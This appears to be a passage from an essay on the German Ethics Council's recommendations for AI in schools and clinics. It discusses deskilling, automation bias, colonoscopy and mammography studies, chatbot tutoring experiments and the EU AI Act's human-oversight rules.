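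In February 2026, the school committee of North Rhine-Westphalia's state parliament held a hearing on a motion by the liberal FDP for an AI action plan covering all schools. Steinhoff (2026), in *Stellungnahme zur Anhörung des Ausschusses für Schule und Bildung*, told the committee that generative AI had ended the human monopoly on producing and receiving language. This change affects schools more deeply than a program for practising subtraction does, because pupils show much of what they have learned by writing.

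### Data, self-study and chatbots

Recommendation 9 has two conflicting aims. The Council wants to strictly protect pupils' privacy whenever anyone collects or passes on their data, but also to allow responsible use of large data sets for the public good, for instance to make forecasts that help teachers. Such a forecast might warn a school early that a pupil is likely to drop out, but it might also stigmatise the pupil, which the Council wants to prevent. The Council is especially critical of attempts to predict success from doubtful measurements, such as those from headsets that record brain activity.

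In recommendation 7, the Council says that pupils should in principle also have access to AI tools for studying on their own. It gives fairness as the reason, since learning programs usually cost money but much less than a private tutor. In 2023 it was thinking mainly of programs designed for learning, such as Subkraki, which holds back the solution so that pupils can find it themselves. A general chatbot, by contrast, will often write the whole essay if a pupil asks.

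The Council discussed chatbots at the webinar in December 2023. Simon said ChatGPT could deceive people in three ways: they might not realise they were dealing with a machine, they might overestimate what it could do, or they might believe false content it had produced. Macgilchrist gave an example of how easily pupils treat a chatbot as a person. A girl who had been talking to a chatbot playing Jay Gatsby, the hero of a novel she was studying, apologised for taking up so much of his time.

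When the moderator asked whether pupils still had to acquire knowledge themselves if AI could supply it, Simon said that they did. Macgilchrist's advice on teaching provides a good reason. She suggested that pupils question a chatbot about things they know well, such as Harry Potter or football, because they then quickly notice what is wrong or missing. Pupils who know little about a subject cannot check the answers in this way. Doris Weßels, a professor of business information systems, said she had changed her university examinations to also assess how students chose and used their tools, and to have them present their work in person.

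According to the German Ethics Council's *Protection, Participation and Empowerment of Children and Adolescents in the Digital World* (2026), 84% of young people aged 12 to 19 used AI tools such as ChatGPT in 2025, up from 38% in 2023, mainly for schoolwork and to find information. The Council warns that minors who hand too many tasks to AI may never acquire basic skills. Experiments can test this by having pupils use AI and then work without it. The Council still thinks AI can help pupils if it coaches them and encourages them to reflect, and cites sources including a research review by Scheiter, Bauer and colleagues (2025), *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Schule*.

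The German Ethics Council also reports that using digital tools outside school tends to harm learning, especially among younger children and those from educationally disadvantaged homes, while targeted use of tutoring systems is associated with better results. This makes recommendation 7 harder to defend as it stands, because giving every child AI for self-study could widen the gap the Council wants to close. But the evidence on use outside school also covers screen time and social media, so it does not show that a good tutoring program at home does harm. The recommendation would be stronger if it distinguished programs that make pupils think from chatbots that do the work for them.

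In its 2026 Opinion, the Council wants schools to have the resources to respond flexibly and to mix digital and analogue methods. It also suggests creating situations in which young people deal with each other without digital technology, but it does not propose banning chatbots from schools. The Council notes that the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to protect minors, does not apply to most generative AI, so it recommends similar European rules for chatbots. Schools alone could do little to protect minors, because pupils also use chatbots at home.

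### Why the Council wants to keep teachers

In recommendation 10, the Council rejects completely replacing teachers with AI and, as in medicine, does not accept a staff shortage as a justification. It argues that pupils need a person who supports them, assesses their progress and takes responsibility for both. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme im Rahmen der Enquetekommission „Künstliche Intelligenz“*, a statement to North Rhine-Westphalia's parliament, van Ackeren-Mindl similarly treats the role of educators and social interaction in school as fixed points.

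The Council cites the coronavirus pandemic as a reminder of how much pupils need other people. The pandemic is good evidence for keeping schools as places where people meet, but weaker evidence that pupils need teachers in particular, because pupils at home were separated from their classmates too. The Council calls a personal counterpart indispensable for understanding, but elsewhere says only that it is questionable whether Bildung can take place without one.

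Recommendation 10 is hardest to apply when teachers are in short supply. A school that cannot find a physics teacher may have to choose between an AI course and no physics at all. The Council says schools should not waste the potential of AI merely because it treats symptoms rather than causes, but governments must not use it as an excuse to stop improving schools. An AI physics course could probably meet both conditions if another teacher remained responsible for the pupils and the school kept looking for a physics teacher.

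## Skill loss and automation bias in clinics and classrooms

Holding doctors and teachers responsible protects patients and pupils only if the doctors and teachers can tell when the software is wrong. The German Ethics Council fears that using the software may gradually erode this ability. Radiologists who leave the search for tumours to a program get out of practice, so they are less able to notice its mistakes and more likely to accept the next result without looking closely. Deskilling therefore strengthens automation bias, which further reduces practice.

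The Council also thinks people trust software because they regard data and calculations as objective and human judgement as subjective. It expects this trust to be strongest when the outcome is uncertain and the consequences are serious. If a doctor always agrees with software that officially only advises, the software in effect makes the decision, but the doctor is still responsible if that decision is wrong. In a statement that Euro Security republished, Council member Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, called automation bias a particular concern and insisted that people must keep "the last word".

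The Council admits that such gradual changes are hard to prove. By the time anyone notices them, a hospital may depend so heavily on the software that going back is difficult.

### A detector that answers only yes or no

One of the Council's examples is a device that checks brain scans for bleeding and reports only "yes" or "no". The Council thinks the device could be useful as a second reader but objects to such a crude result. It would like doctors to see how likely a bleed is, where it is and what might have caused it, perhaps alongside similar cases.

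The following example is not from the Opinion. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the device is right on 90% of the scans with a bleed and 90% of those without one.

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Device answers "yes" | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Device answers "no" | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 patients the device flags, only 45 (32%) have a bleed. A doctor who knows that the device is "90% accurate" could easily think the figure is 90%.

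A probability, unlike a simple "yes", would help the doctor tell these 140 patients apart. Perhaps 40 have a high score, and 32 of those 40 (80%) have a bleed, compared with 13 of the other 100. A location would also help, because the doctor could check the marked spot and see, for instance, a harmless calcium deposit, which can look like blood on a scan.

The answer "no" creates a different problem, because it is hard to stay alert when checking so rarely makes a difference. The device misses 5 bleeds among the 860 scans it marks "no", so a doctor who rechecks them all will find a mistake about once in every 172 scans. If the device were right 99% of the time, that would fall to about once in every 1,900. Better software thus makes it harder to keep checking, though it also reduces the harm if the doctor stops. Probabilities could help by showing which "no" scans were close calls.

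This assumes the probabilities are accurate. If only half of the patients with a score of 80% have a bleed, the score may mislead the doctor more than a simple "yes" would.

### The Council's remedies

In medical recommendation 3, the German Ethics Council asks for decision support systems that present results in a way that counteracts automation bias and reminds doctors to check whether a result is plausible. In recommendation 7, it says people who routinely use AI need the expertise to interpret its results and must check them carefully. It also wants specific further training to keep doctors from losing their knowledge and practical skills, including hands-on skills.

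In school recommendation 6, the Council similarly wants teachers' initial and later training to include courses on AI, which should address deskilling and the danger of a narrower approach to teaching. If a program always finds the misunderstanding behind a pupil's wrong answer, for example, the teacher gets less practice at finding it. The Council also wants pupils and parents to learn more about using AI.

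Elsewhere in the Opinion, the Council mentions two other safeguards. One is a warning notice, which some systems already display. The other is a duty for professionals to explain why they adopted a machine's proposal, for instance by citing their own experience or a discussion with colleagues. Such a duty would change the incentives, because doctors may otherwise expect to have to justify a decision only when they overrule the software.

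A duty to give reasons could easily become a formality. In the example above, a doctor who always agreed with the device would have to write 1,000 explanations, and would probably soon copy the same sentence each time. The duty would work better if it applied only to grave or uncertain decisions. Even then, some doctors might reject good advice to avoid the paperwork.

German doctors' organisations share the Council's concern. Delegates at the 128th German Medical Assembly voted 157 to 18, with 18 abstentions, for a resolution on responsible AI, according to heise online's *Doctors call for responsible use of AI*. The resolution says AI must not lead to a loss of medical expertise and experience. Slides from Ärztekammer Nordrhein, the medical chamber for the North Rhine region, propose that clinics keep procedures that work without AI and that doctors keep learning the skills they require.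 This is more demanding than a course on how AI works, because doctors would have to keep practising without AI.

### Do doctors lose their skills?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compares examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software and in the three months after.

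Sánchez reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. At those rates, doctors would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients out of every 1,000. The margin of error runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But this was an observational study of two short periods, and Sánchez notes that the season, the mix of patients or some other trend could explain part of the fall.

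A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
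|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software clearly helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, they performed about as well as they had at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed at any stage.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Deskilling may therefore disappear once a doctor has worked without AI for a while. But most hospitals that buy such software intend to keep using it, so the Polish study is closer to what would happen there if the software suddenly failed.

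The Norwegian trial's results are also consistent with some loss of skill. The less experienced doctors did their last set of examinations on average 17 months after their first, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss. Three of them did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of roughly five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. These doctors also did no better with AI than without it. If they paid little attention to the software, they would have had little reason to lose their own skills.

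An eye-tracking study that Pedersen and colleagues cite suggests how doctors might lose skills. Doctors' eyes moved a shorter distance when they used the software, perhaps because they searched less and waited for it to mark something.

AI might even help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared the later work of endoscopists who had trained with and without AI. Those who had trained with it did better on measures of quality, but there were only six doctors in the study, so differences in talent could have affected the result. Still, trainees could plausibly learn from software that shows them growths they have overlooked, since they steer the camera and inspect the bowel themselves. The Council's argument applies better to software that takes over a step completely.

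### Do doctors follow wrong advice?

Evidence that doctors follow wrong advice is stronger, because researchers can plant mistakes and measure how doctors respond. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%.

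The study supports the Council's view that experience helps people resist bad advice, but it compares different radiologists and does not follow the same ones as they lose practice. Experience also gave only partial protection, since even the most experienced radiologists did much worse when the advice was wrong.

Explanations of an AI's advice seem to do little to help clinicians notice its mistakes. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised study in which 457 American clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases and chest X-rays. Their accuracy was 73% without AI and fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw advice from a deliberately biased model. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, which could have alerted them to the error. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points,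 and the difference between the two declines could be due to chance. Marking the location of a suspected bleed may therefore help a doctor check it, but does not ensure that the doctor will notice a mistake.

Training doctors to evaluate AI critically does not always prevent automation bias either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Half received ChatGPT's unaltered advice on six written cases, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. Doctors given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed advice. The training may still have reduced the harm, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

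Displaying the software's confidence has had mixed results. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked people to predict strangers' incomes with help from AI. Participants relied on the AI more when it was more confident, as they should, but their decisions did not become more accurate overall. Knowing that the AI is unsure helps only someone who can do better than the AI in those cases, so doctors still need their own skill even when the software displays its confidence.

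Having people form their own judgement first is more promising. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice on healthier meals, such as asking for their own decision before showing the advice. People followed wrong advice less often than when they only received an explanation with it, but they liked these designs less. The participants were not doctors, so hospitals would need to test the idea. The German mammography study used a similar order for suspicious scans, which also keeps radiologists in practice but saves them less time.

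### Pupils who practise with a chatbot

Unlike doctors, who can lose a skill they already have, pupils may never acquire it. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, tested this with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. The pupils practised mathematics with their usual materials, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a version that gave hints written with teachers' help and was told not to reveal the solution. They then took a test without AI.

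During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher. On the test, however, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, and pupils who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as those who had never had it.

This is good evidence that marks earned with AI can hide a lack of learning. A teacher who saw only the practice results would have thought both chatbots were a great success. The experiment covered only a few practice sessions in one subject at one school, so it does not show what happens over several years. It also does not show whether teachers lose skills. But it suggests that the design of the tool matters a great deal, and that schools should regularly test pupils without it.

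### Skills people can give up

Some skills are not worth keeping once technology replaces them. Doctors once tasted urine to diagnose diabetes, but they no longer need to because laboratories can measure sugar accurately. If software reads scans better than any doctor, one could argue that doctors should let that skill go too and spend the time on something more useful.

The German Ethics Council writes that having people do less themselves can be an advantage, for example if relying on partly automated diagnosis leads to fewer mistakes. But it wants decisions about delegation to consider the long-term effects. Doctors may still need a delegated skill to train their successors or to work when the technology is unavailable. On schools, the Council says ChatGPT makes it necessary to reconsider which abilities pupils still need and which may have become less important.

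These reasons do not apply equally to every skill. A hospital could prepare for a system failure with a second system or a small group of specialists who stay in practice, so not every doctor would need to keep the skill. More doctors need it if they have to check each result, but it makes little sense to preserve the skill for checks that do not improve care.

Giving up skills is riskier in school because pupils need some of them to learn others. A pupil who always leaves subtraction to a calculator may not notice an absurd result caused by a typing error, and will struggle with algebra later. An adult who already understands subtraction loses much less by using a calculator.

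### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its results, overrule it and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

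The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in education and to 2 August 2028 for those in medical devices. The education rules cover software that evaluates what pupils have learned, including when it uses the results to steer their learning, so they probably apply to many intelligent tutoring systems. The medical rules cover AI in devices that an independent body must assess before sale, which would normally include a haemorrhage detector.

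Patients have some protection during the delay because the Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of errors in use. Schools have no comparable approval procedure.

Article 14 matches the Council's recommendation 3 quite closely, but the trial with trained doctors in Pakistan suggests that being aware of automation bias may not be enough to avoid it. The Act also does not explicitly require hospitals to test how well their doctors work without AI, so a hospital could comply without noticing that its doctors were losing their skills.
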